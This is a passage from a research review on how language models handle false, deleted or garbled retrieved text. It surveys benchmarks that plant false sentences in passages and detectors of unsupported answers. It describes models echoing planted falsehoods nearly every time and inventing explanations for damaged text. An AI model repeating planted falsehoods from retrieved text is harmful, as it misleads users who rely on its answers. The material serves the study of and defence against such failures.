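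Claude gave the planted answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 97.6%, DeepSeek about 96% and Llama about 85%. Overrides, abstentions and hallucinated answers together therefore made up at most 0.9% of Claude's responses, 1.6% of GPT-5.5's and 2.4% of Gemini's.

The three leading models answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so they often had no correct memory that could contradict it. But they also followed the sentence 97–99% of the time on the most popular third of the subjects, which they should know best. The scoring may have slightly inflated the rates at which models followed the sentence, because a program searched each response for the planted name and would also have counted responses that mentioned the name only to correct it.

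In a second test, the model first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. Claude then gave the planted answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. GPT-5.5 switched to it for 95% of the least popular subjects and 71% of the most popular. As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in this test.

A third test used 100 of the questions and changed only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models almost always gave the planted answer. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they gave it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time.

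Those percentages seem to leave out many responses. For Gemini, the published figure is 11.8%, but a separate breakdown by popularity implies that the model gave the planted answer to 6 of the 100 questions. Six is 11.8% of 51, so the calculation leaves out 49 responses. The same arithmetic works for the other models, and the paper's test statistics fit the resulting counts.

| Told to use its own knowledge, 100 questions | Planted answer | Trained answer | Neither |
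|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The missing responses are presumably ones that matched neither answer, since the paper also excludes those from its main analysis of the second test. Many may be refusals or hedges. Some may be correct, because the program ignored words shorter than six letters and could miss a short surname. Others may be hallucinated answers. The near-total obedience in the first test therefore doesn't mean that leading models have stopped giving third answers. They may do so more often when someone tells them to distrust the text. (An instruction of this kind can also have the opposite effect: in *FutureBench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes gave up a correct answer for the planted one when told to verify the passage.)

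### Why earlier studies disagree

Some researchers have reported that models keep to the answers they learned in training, and others that models adopt almost any claim in the text they are given. *Three Regimes* argues that these researchers studied three different situations. In the first, the model sees one document, and its answer depends mostly on how coherent the document is. In the second, the model's own answer is also a factor, for example because the model has already stated it, and the outcome depends on how well the model learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

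The paper's own tests support the last two parts, because changing the conversation or the instruction changed the results even though the false sentences stayed the same. The paper didn't test the first part, which rests on a contrast between two older studies. According to *Three Regimes*, models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the 2021 swap experiment, but followed it about 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues used fluent passages.

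The 47% figure is doubtful because it is close to how often the 2021 readers gave the planted answer, rather than the original, on Natural Questions. Comparing models that keep the original answer with models that give the planted one also leaves out the roughly one third of their answers that were neither. Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so fluency isn't the only difference.

The evidence that the task matters is stronger. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task. A conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it lowered accuracy when the model had to answer from the passage or from memory, as with the fall in GPT-5.2's score described earlier.

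Sun and colleagues also set tasks in which the model should report both its own answer and the conflicting one. They sorted the errors by which answer the model gave and averaged the results over the models.

| Task and passage | Only the model's own answer | Only the conflicting answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine memory with one passage | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| The same, with the passage repeated | 15% | 46% | 39% |
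| Compare two conflicting passages | 37% | 23% | 39% |
| The same, with the conflicting passage repeated | 15% | 48% | 37% |

Repetition shifted the models from their own answer to the conflicting one, but it hardly changed how often they gave neither. These rates are shares of errors, not of all answers. The models chose from four written options, so the results show that a conflict can lead to a third answer, but not that the models made one up. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, didn't do much better than Qwen2.5 7B on the task with two plausible conflicting passages, scoring 59.7 to Qwen's 60.2.

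### A direct count of absent answers

One recent test, *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), does count wrong answers that are missing from the supplied text. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has five options: the correct answer, a planted answer, two other wrong answers and "insufficient information". The researchers made sure that the two other wrong answers never appeared in the question or the passages, so a model that picks either one has given an answer the text doesn't contain.

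Each question came with two kinds of misleading passage. If a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the false passage would give the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015. The other passage would correctly state the 2016 wage, which doesn't answer the question. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were tested, and the table covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage.

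| Passage | Correct | Planted | Abstained | Wrong and absent from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| True, but about something else | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Instruction-tuned models almost never gave a wrong answer that was absent from the passage when the passage stated a falsehood. Such answers were about six times as common, though still rare, when the passage was true but didn't quite answer the question. This fits the idea that a model can repeat a clear false statement but has to find an answer elsewhere when the passage doesn't offer one.

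The multiple-choice format probably lowers both figures. The models had to return a single letter, and only two of the options were wrong answers absent from the passage, while a model that writes freely can give any name or number. Limiting the test to questions the models already knew also removes most cases where they remember a wrong answer. Without a passage, the models picked one of those two wrong answers on 20.7% of the full set.

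### When true and false passages arrive together

A search usually returns several passages, and only some may be false. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, with three passages for each question. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in a confident, encyclopedic style. The table shows how often each model got a question right without the passages but not with them.

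| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The first row is surprising, since the models lost around 40% of their correct answers with no false passage. Yigit-Sert points out that an automatic search chose the clean passages, so some may have been noisy or incomplete. Many of these errors also seem to have been hedges. Yigit-Sert rated how assertive each wrong response was on a scale from 0 to 2, and errors with three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher on average than errors with clean passages. The errors with clean passages therefore averaged at most about 0.4, so around 60% or more of them had the lowest rating, for uncertain or hedged replies.

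False passages added 19 percentage points to GPT-4o's losses and 15 to Llama's, and they made the wrong answers much more assertive. In one example, the model changed its estimate of the neurons in a human brain from 86 billion to the 97 billion given in the false passages. Yigit-Sert doesn't count answers that repeat the false passages separately from other errors, so the results can't give a rate of hallucinated answers. The sample is also small, with 74 known questions for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama.

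The order of the passages can matter as much as their number. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models gave the planted answer 3.9% of the time when the true passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false one did. Wrong answers absent from both passages stayed below 0.3% in either order.

### Do fluent passages and stronger models make hallucinated answers rarer?

The table puts the main results side by side.

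| Study | Models | False text | Echo | Neither correct nor planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5 reader | One passage with a swapped name | About 47% | About 36%, perhaps half of it absent from the passage |
| Setiawan, plain instruction | Open, 3.8–8 billion parameters | One altered passage among five | 31% | 20%, contents unknown, plus 47% abstentions |
| Wang and colleagues | Open, 8–32 billion parameters | One false claim | 75% | 0.3% absent from the text, plus 6% abstentions |
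| *Three Regimes*, first test | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One false sentence | 98–99% | At most 2.4%, including abstentions |

The values in the last column decrease from top to bottom, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to stronger models or better passages. Wang and colleagues used multiple choice. The models in GRAB-RAG had four extra passages to copy from and were often wrong when given no passages. The sentence in *Three Regimes* has no surrounding details that could contradict it, though it is no more fluent than an altered Wikipedia passage.

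Comparisons within a single study are more useful, but their results are mixed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, larger versions of the same model gave the planted answer more often: 64% of the time for Qwen3 8B, 71% for the 14B version and 85% for the 32B version. All other responses, including correct ones, therefore made up a smaller share. In GRAB-RAG, the leftover group followed no such pattern, making up 37% of answers for the smallest model, 33% for the middle one and 39% for the largest. On fluency, leaving out GRAB-RAG's broken passages raised the average answer rate only from 33.0% to 34.1%, and Setiawan doesn't report how the share of each kind of answer changed.

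Tests of newer models mostly measure whether they warn the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, polished articles that contradicted facts all five knew. On multiple-choice questions about those facts, the models mostly chose the planted answer, though the GPT and Claude models kept their own answer more often than the others. When the models had to use the articles in a realistic task, they pointed out the conflict nearly every time if the article was very implausible, but only about a quarter of the time if it was highly plausible. The multiple-choice results include an "other" category, but it also counts empty and malformed replies.

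There is good evidence that a strong model given one clear false statement, and no reason to doubt it, will nearly always repeat it, so few of its answers can be hallucinated. In the first test of *Three Regimes*, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave something other than the planted answer at most 2.4% of the time. This evidence doesn't extend to models told to doubt the text. When told to use their own knowledge, the same three models gave neither the planted nor the trained answer to between 18 and 49 questions out of 100. Nobody has yet published a check of what those responses were.

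## When the answer is removed or garbled instead of replaced

A passage can lose its answer without gaining a false one. If a deletion leaves only "The United States declared war on April 6, 1917", a model asked who the US fought has no false answer to copy. It may still answer "Germany" from memory, or it can abstain, copy something irrelevant such as the date, or name a wrong country that the passage doesn't mention, such as Spain.

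When the correct answer has been removed from a passage or garbled, every wrong answer is either a misreading or a hallucinated answer (a wrong memory or a new invention). Searching the passage for the wrong answer's words would roughly separate the two. Most of the main tests only count wrong answers, so their figures are upper limits on hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers may be more common here than after a replacement, because Fusion-in-Decoder gave answers absent from its passages much more often when the search had missed the correct answer.

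Abstaining is usually the right response because the passage no longer gives the answer. A correct answer from the model's memory may be more useful to the person asking, but they can't check it against the passage.

### What counts as enough information

Joren and colleagues call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. The passage that names Taiwan is sufficient, and the one that names no enemy is not. A passage is also insufficient if it supports several answers and gives no way to choose between them. Because the label depends only on the question and the text, a system can apply it without knowing the correct answer, but the label doesn't show whether the text contains a planted falsehood.

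A passage can be on the right subject and still be insufficient to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "404 Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage explaining that the error means a server can't find a page is insufficient, while one that names CERN is sufficient, even though the story about the room is a myth.

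To label large datasets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro break each question into smaller ones, answer those from the text, and then classify the text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the original question. It classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of questions in Musique, a dataset whose questions each combine two to four facts, and for about 23% in FreshQA, where people had chosen web pages to support the answers. Models therefore often receive too little information even when nobody has damaged the text.

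### How often models answer anyway

The text was sufficient to answer 63 of the 115 difficult questions that people had labelled by hand, and insufficient for the other 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
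| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text, but they differed more in how they handled the rest. Claude was wrong on 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient text and 19 of the 52 with insufficient text, while GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. Each answer changes the figures in the last three columns by about 2 points, but the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance. The two halves of the table cover different questions, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the answer from a sufficient passage.

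Joren and colleagues call every wrong answer a hallucination, so the share of answers that are both wrong and absent from the text could be much lower than the figures in the last column. The researchers deliberately included closely related text, often mentioning a name from the question, so the models had plenty of wrong names to copy.

Some insufficient passages contain only part of the information needed to answer. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model can still answer correctly by remembering the role, but if it misremembers, it gives a hallucinated answer even though it read the passage correctly.

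Models abstain less often with insufficient text than with none, so they can make more errors. Rashtchian and Juan, two of the paper's co-authors, report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. This rise probably overstates the effect of the text. In the paper's charts, the results without text cover a whole dataset, but the results with insufficient text cover only the questions for which the search had failed, and these may be harder.

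Joren and colleagues also report that models abstained less often after receiving search results. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The models may have answered many of the additional questions correctly, since search results often contain the answer.

Search results can reduce errors for a model that already guesses freely. Mistral 7B answered 63.6% of Musique questions wrongly without search results and 59.4% with them. On HotpotQA, its error rate fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. These figures don't contradict the result for Gemma, because they combine cases where the search results were sufficient to answer the question with cases where they weren't. The danger seems greatest for models that would otherwise have abstained.

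### Deleting the answer from a good passage

A more direct test is to delete only the answer from a passage that contains it. *RARE* (2025), a robustness test for retrieval systems, removes the sentence or words containing the answer as one of its changes to documents. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make such deletions in passages from ten question-answering datasets, adding a sentence where needed to keep the text coherent. This produced about 2,400 questions, and human checkers agreed more than 98% of the time about whether the questions could still be answered from the passages.

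In one example, a passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took transit in 2015. The question is which group was larger in 2009. Ming and colleagues told the models to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it lacked the information. A model that answers "carpooling" fails, even though that may well be true and the word is in the passage.

A second test, with 1,500 questions, joins an original passage to an altered one. For example, one passage gives the tiger's name in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and the other as William Shakespeare. The instructions for this test were to answer "conflict" if the text contained conflicting answers. The table gives the share of responses that followed each instruction, including those that used other wordings.

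| Model | Answer removed: "unknown" | Passages disagree: "conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |

The two best models nearly always reported a conflict but missed more than a third of the deletions. Perhaps a conflict is easier to notice than a deletion because both answers are there to compare. Gemma did better on the deletions, so a model that does well on one test won't necessarily do well on the other. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

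The remaining 37% of Claude's responses to the deletions include misreadings and correct answers from memory. Ming and colleagues don't classify them, so we can't treat 37% as the rate of hallucinated answers. The scoring may also have missed some failures, because it counted any response containing the word "not" as "unknown". This made little difference for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised the score of one Phi-3 model from 7.4% to 25.3%.

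In GRAB-RAG, Llama 3.1 8B answered at most 1% of the questions when told to abstain if the evidence was missing. In FaithEval, it failed to say "unknown" on 60% of the questions from Natural Questions and 55% of those from HotpotQA, the same two datasets that GRAB-RAG used. The instructions, selection of questions and passages all differed. GRAB-RAG used other passages from the search that happened to lack the answer, while FaithEval used the original passage with the answer removed and little else changed. A passage that has lost only its answer may be much harder to recognise as useless.

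FaithEval's third test does plant a false answer. Each of its 1,000 multiple-choice science questions comes with a passage supporting a wrong option, for instance that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. Ming and colleagues count the planted option as correct because they want the model to follow the passage. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the original questions right without a passage, and chose the planted option 47.5% of the time when given the passage. The other 52.5% must include many true answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model invented an answer.

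### Why related passages draw out wrong answers

If a useless passage is more likely to draw out an answer when it looks useful, a better search system could make the problem worse. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested this by giving a model one question and one passage that neither contained nor implied the answer. They told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question, and defined the passage's distracting effect as:

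distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.2, the distracting effect is 0.8, which is the probability of giving any answer, including a correct one from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use this measure mainly to compare passages for the same question, since the model's memory should affect them all similarly.

Useless passages were more distracting when the search ranked them higher. Re-ranking the results with a second program, a common way to improve a search, made the useless passages near the top even more distracting. This makes sense because a passage that the search wrongly ranks as relevant is also likely to mislead the model.

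The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of useless passage. The first discussed a related topic. The other three mentioned a wrong answer but called it hypothetical, denied it, or presented it as uncertain. The related-topic passages were the least distracting on average and the uncertain ones the most. Passages therefore seem to be more distracting when they contain a wrong answer to copy. A model that copies one has misread the passage rather than invented an answer.

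A model can copy a wrong answer even when it also has the right passage. Falcon 3 3B, a small open model, was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, while a second passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a common misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Across seven models, adding a highly distracting passage beside the correct one lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. These figures don't show how many of the new errors were copied.

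The table shows how three of these tests would score the same responses to the war passage with no enemy named.

| Response | Sufficiency study | Answer-removal test | Distracting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany" | Correct | Failure | Distracted |
| "April 6, 1917" | Hallucination | Failure | Distracted |
| "Spain" | Hallucination | Failure | Distracted |
| "The passage does not say" | Abstention | Correct | Not distracted |

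None of them separates "Spain" from "April 6, 1917", which is the distinction needed to count hallucinated answers.

An older test went further and called a response a hallucination even if the model had given no answer. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don’t Know*, built NoMIRACL, a set of questions in 18 languages with up to ten Wikipedia passages each. For some questions, native speakers had judged every passage irrelevant. The models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", and the researchers calculated:

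hallucination rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of these questions for which the model wrongly said that an answer was present, and TN is the number for which it said it didn't know. One question asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search had returned passages on AC voltage controllers and calculator keyboards, but none of them explained the button. A model that said "yes" had misjudged the passages, but it didn't have to say what it thought the answer was.

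On this measure, GPT-4's rate was 35.5%, and Llama 2 models' rates were above 80%. Much of this reflects each model's tendency to answer "yes". In English, Llama 2 70B answered "yes", meaning that the answer was present, for 97.6% of the questions with only irrelevant passages and for all of those with a relevant one. Mistral 7B answered "yes" for only 8.0% of the first group, but wrongly answered "no" for 60.8% of the second. A few models answered the questions from memory instead of following the instructions. Aya-101, a multilingual model, did so for 10.8% of the English questions with irrelevant passages, but Thakur and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were wrong.

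### Documents that mislead and documents that only distract

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, published in October, compared planted falsehoods with milder damage in a single experiment. They started from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each question into a short reference document. The document repeats the question, states the correct answer and its letter, and lists all four options. Claude 3 Haiku then damaged each document in four ways:

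- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with another of the four options.
- Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit in the correct answer but keeps its letter.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three sentences that are off the topic.

Each kind of damage came in subtle, moderate and obvious versions. Five models answered 700 questions under every condition, with five retrieved documents per question. The table shows results averaged over the three levels of severity.

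| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |

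Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean documents, and 27.2% with factually corrupted ones, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. A model's accuracy without documents was a poor predictor of its accuracy with factually corrupted ones. Qwen scored higher than Opus without documents, but 45 points lower after factual corruption.

Severity mattered less than the kind of damage. Each model's scores differed by at most 4 points across the three levels of factual corruption. With contradictions, Sonnet did worst at the moderate level (41.1%) and about equally well at the other two (55.7% and 56.1%). Claude 3 Haiku set these levels, and nobody checked whether people would find the "obvious" errors easier to spot.

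In Yang and colleagues' tests, the documents with typos or off-topic text still stated the answer. The typos left the correct letter in place, and the off-topic sentences were added without removing anything. The large gap between the first two kinds of damage and the last two therefore doesn't show that false information is far more harmful than missing information. Yang and colleagues interpret the gap in roughly that way, describing typos and off-topic text as damage that merely withholds information.

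(One part of the paper says that relevance poisoning replaces the useful content, while its appendix says that the new text is added. The scores fit the appendix. If filler had replaced the answer, Llama should have scored nearer to the 42.3% it managed with no documents than to 94.0%.)

The experiment compares documents that give a false answer with documents that still give the right one. It has no condition in which the answer is removed, so it can't show whether removing an answer does less harm than replacing it.

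The multiple-choice format also can't detect hallucinated answers. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each response and compared it with the correct letter. Because every document lists all four options, any option a model chooses is already in the supplied text. A model that declined to answer would at best have been marked wrong. Yang and colleagues chose this format because it makes scoring reliable, and they note that the results may not apply to questions with free-form answers.

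### Scanning and typing errors

Garbled text can have any of these effects, depending on which characters change. A model can probably still read "Gerrnany" as Germany. If a scanner turns 1917 into 1977, the passage contains a false date that looks like any other, and a model that repeats it gives an echo. If the scanner drops the word "Germany", the passage no longer contains the answer.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text so that a search system can use them. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how errors in this conversion affect answers, using 8,561 pages from textbooks, legal documents, newspapers and other sources. Even with the best OCR software, results were at least 14% worse than with text that people had corrected. Misread content consistently made results worse, while formatting errors, such as stray markup, affected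 some search systems and models more than others.

Zhang and colleagues scored the models' responses with F1, which measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "Germany", then "Taiwan", "Spain" and "The passage does not say" all score zero. F1 therefore can't show whether a model repeated a scanning error, invented an answer or abstained. The researchers had removed questions that models could answer without the documents, so few correct answers could have come from memory. Checking the wrong answers would therefore have shown fairly directly what models do with damaged text.

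Studies of smaller character errors also tend to report accuracy. *Lost in OCR Translation* (2025) describes MultiOCR-QA, a multilingual test in which character-level scanning errors significantly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite GARAG, an earlier test of typing errors that used artificial mistakes in plain text. In *RAGStress*, typos in numbers lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 10 points, but the surviving letters make that a weak test of whether a model can cope with a wrong digit.

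Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, come closer to showing where the errors arise. They collected 570 difficult documents, including handwritten pages, very long receipts and tables that run over several pages. Another model graded both the final answers and how much of the needed evidence the search had found. On very long and very wide pages, both scores were 20 to 22 points lower with text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best OCR system in their tests, than with perfect text. This suggests that the search missed the evidence, as it would if the answer had been removed.

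On pages that use colour, underlining or crossed-out words to carry meaning, the evidence score fell by only 10.6 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41.2. The search had mostly found the right text, but the model still answered wrongly because the text had lost the formatting that made it clear. Watermarks did much less harm, presumably because the model could work out a damaged word from the words around it. OCR systems scored about 80% on watermarked pages, yet 90% of the answers were right.

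In one example from Sun and colleagues, a contract set a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier terms of 90 days and $5,000 crossed out. The OCR software read every character correctly but ignored the crossing-out, so the text became "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model failed to identify the terms in force and blamed "drafting errors" in the contract. The contract had no such errors and the text didn't mention any, so the model had made up an explanation for damage that the text didn't show. If it had answered "90 days", it would have been copying from the text.

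## Detecting an answer that the passage does not support

People can check a few hundred answers by hand, but a system that answers thousands of questions a day needs an automatic detector. Most detectors for retrieval-augmented generation check whether the supplied text supports the answer. The table lists four kinds, roughly from least to most computation.

| Detector | What goes in | What it computes | Main cost |
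|---|---|---|---|
| Span matching | Answer and passages | Whether the answer's words occur in the text | Almost none |
| Entailment model | Question, answer and passages | The probability that the text implies the answer | One run of a small model |
| Activation probe | Question, answer and passages | A weighted sum of numbers inside a second model | One run of a larger model, plus labelled examples for training |
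| Sampled uncertainty | Several answers to the same question | How unlikely or varied the answers are | Writing the extra answers |

### Searching for the answer's words

Span matching flags any answer whose exact words appear in none of the passages. In *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied it to a Fusion-in-Decoder reader with 406 million parameters and 100 passages per question. It flagged 6.2% of the reader's answers on Natural Questions and 11.2% on TriviaQA. These figures include correct answers worded differently from the passages, so they aren't rates of hallucinated answers.

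In one case, the reader wrote "guitar-electric transmission" where the passage had "turbo-electric transmission". In another, it gave the number of Cracker Barrel restaurants as 639, a figure it had learned in training from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. The passage came from a 2018 copy and had 645.

If an answer does not appear in the passages, a system can drop it or replace it with words from a passage. Xu and colleagues started the replacement at the passage word the reader attended to most while writing the first token of its answer, and ended it at the word the reader attended to most while writing the last token. In the first example, this method picked out "turbo-electric transmission". The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

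| What the system does with an absent answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Drops it | 58.9% | 76.6% |
| Replaces it | 59.6% | 80.5% |

Dropping an answer lowers this score only if the answer was correct. On 3.4% of TriviaQA questions, therefore, the reader gave a correct answer that the word search couldn't find in the text. Replacing absent answers gained more correct answers than it lost, but this reader had also been trained to locate answers in the text. For a version without that training, replacing them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 79.4% to 77.8%.

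The comparison covers only questions where at least one passage contained the correct answer, so copying from the text had a good chance of working. If the only passage names Taiwan, replacing unsupported answers with one from the text could turn both "Spain" and "Germany" into "Taiwan". Dropping the two answers would lose a correct answer in one case but wouldn't add a false one. Span matching also misses answers that come from misreading the passage, because their words appear in the text.

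### Asking whether the text implies the answer

An entailment model judges one statement at a time, such as "The United States fought Spain in World War I". To check a longer response, a system can match each sentence with the passage that supports it best, then take the score of the weakest sentence:

support = min over sentences of [max over passages of P(passage implies sentence)]

If three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the response scores 0.20, so one unsupported sentence is enough to flag it.

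Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined this rule with two measures of similarity between the response and the passages, and set the resulting detector's threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. The detector raised no false alarms when the hallucinations were answers taken from other questions. However, it flagged 88% of the faithful responses in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the unsupported words, and all of the faithful responses in HaluEval, which has false answers written by ChatGPT. A detector that does well on swapped answers may therefore be useless on errors that fit the passage's subject.

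GPT-4o-mini did better than Sinha's detector when asked to judge the HaluEval answers directly. It wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha's detector still flagged about 78% of faithful answers when its threshold was lowered to catch the same share of hallucinations.

Sinha's conclusion that measures of this kind can't detect realistic hallucinations seems too strong. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) split long answers into single claims and scored each with AlignScore, a model trained to check claims against a text. AlignScore ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 86% of the time. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from claims that the passage only partly supports. For example, one passage said that most chestnuts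 ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the language model's answer said that this was the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gave that claim 0.61.

According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated spans unmarked, so some detections counted as false alarms may be correct.

### Reading another model's internal state

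A probe is a simple formula that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave an "observer" model a source text followed by a sentence to check. They took the list of activations h from one layer at the sentence's final full stop and calculated:

s = w · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe predicts a hallucination when the score is above zero. The observer reads only the finished text, so the method also works when outsiders cannot access the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

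The researchers tested the probe on two sets of news summaries, each containing a sentence that a GPT-4.1 model wrote with or without a made-up detail. They also wrote ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, as when a man who has been bald for years goes for a haircut. They scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

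The probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two news sets and 0.75 on ContraTales, or 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter observer. On ContraTales, word overlap between the sentence and the story scored 0.66, and looking for new names scored 0.55. A probe trained on one news set also worked well on the other, while the word-overlap score fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

O'Neill and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations of a small Gemma model as it began a summary. A strong push towards hallucination produced a hallucination rate of 86%. An equally strong push the other way lowered it to 35%, but 84% of the summaries repeated themselves. On ordinary web text, the passages that the probe rated least like hallucinations were also very repetitive. The probe may therefore respond partly to whether a sentence repeats earlier text, and so rate repeated text as less like a hallucination.

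The near-perfect news scores also come from hallucinations that a model wrote on request, which may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used RAGTruth's human labels instead. They averaged the activations over the whole response and trained on 15,090 examples. O'Neill and colleagues had published a probe on a separate model the year before, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier one. The table shows how often each detector ranked an unsupported response above a supported one, where guessing would score 50%.

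| Detector | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Probe, four observer models | 88–89% |
| LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported words | 86% |
| MiniCheck, an entailment-style checker | 66% |
| The same four observers, asked directly | 42–73% |

The comparison with MiniCheck favors the probe, because the probe was trained on RAGTruth's labels and MiniCheck wasn't. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same labels, came close to the probe. The last row is more surprising, since the observers' activations contained information that their stated verdicts didn't reflect. However, Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

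The probe took 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per response on a data-centre chip. It performed worse when errors were rare. For responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained unsupported content, its F1 at the default threshold was 0.40. All the responses came from models released in 2023, so its performance on current models is unknown.

### Measuring how unsure the model is

Uncertainty scores don't look for support in the text. They assume that a model is less sure of its wrong answers. One common score samples B answers, r₁ to r_B, and averages their negative log probabilities:

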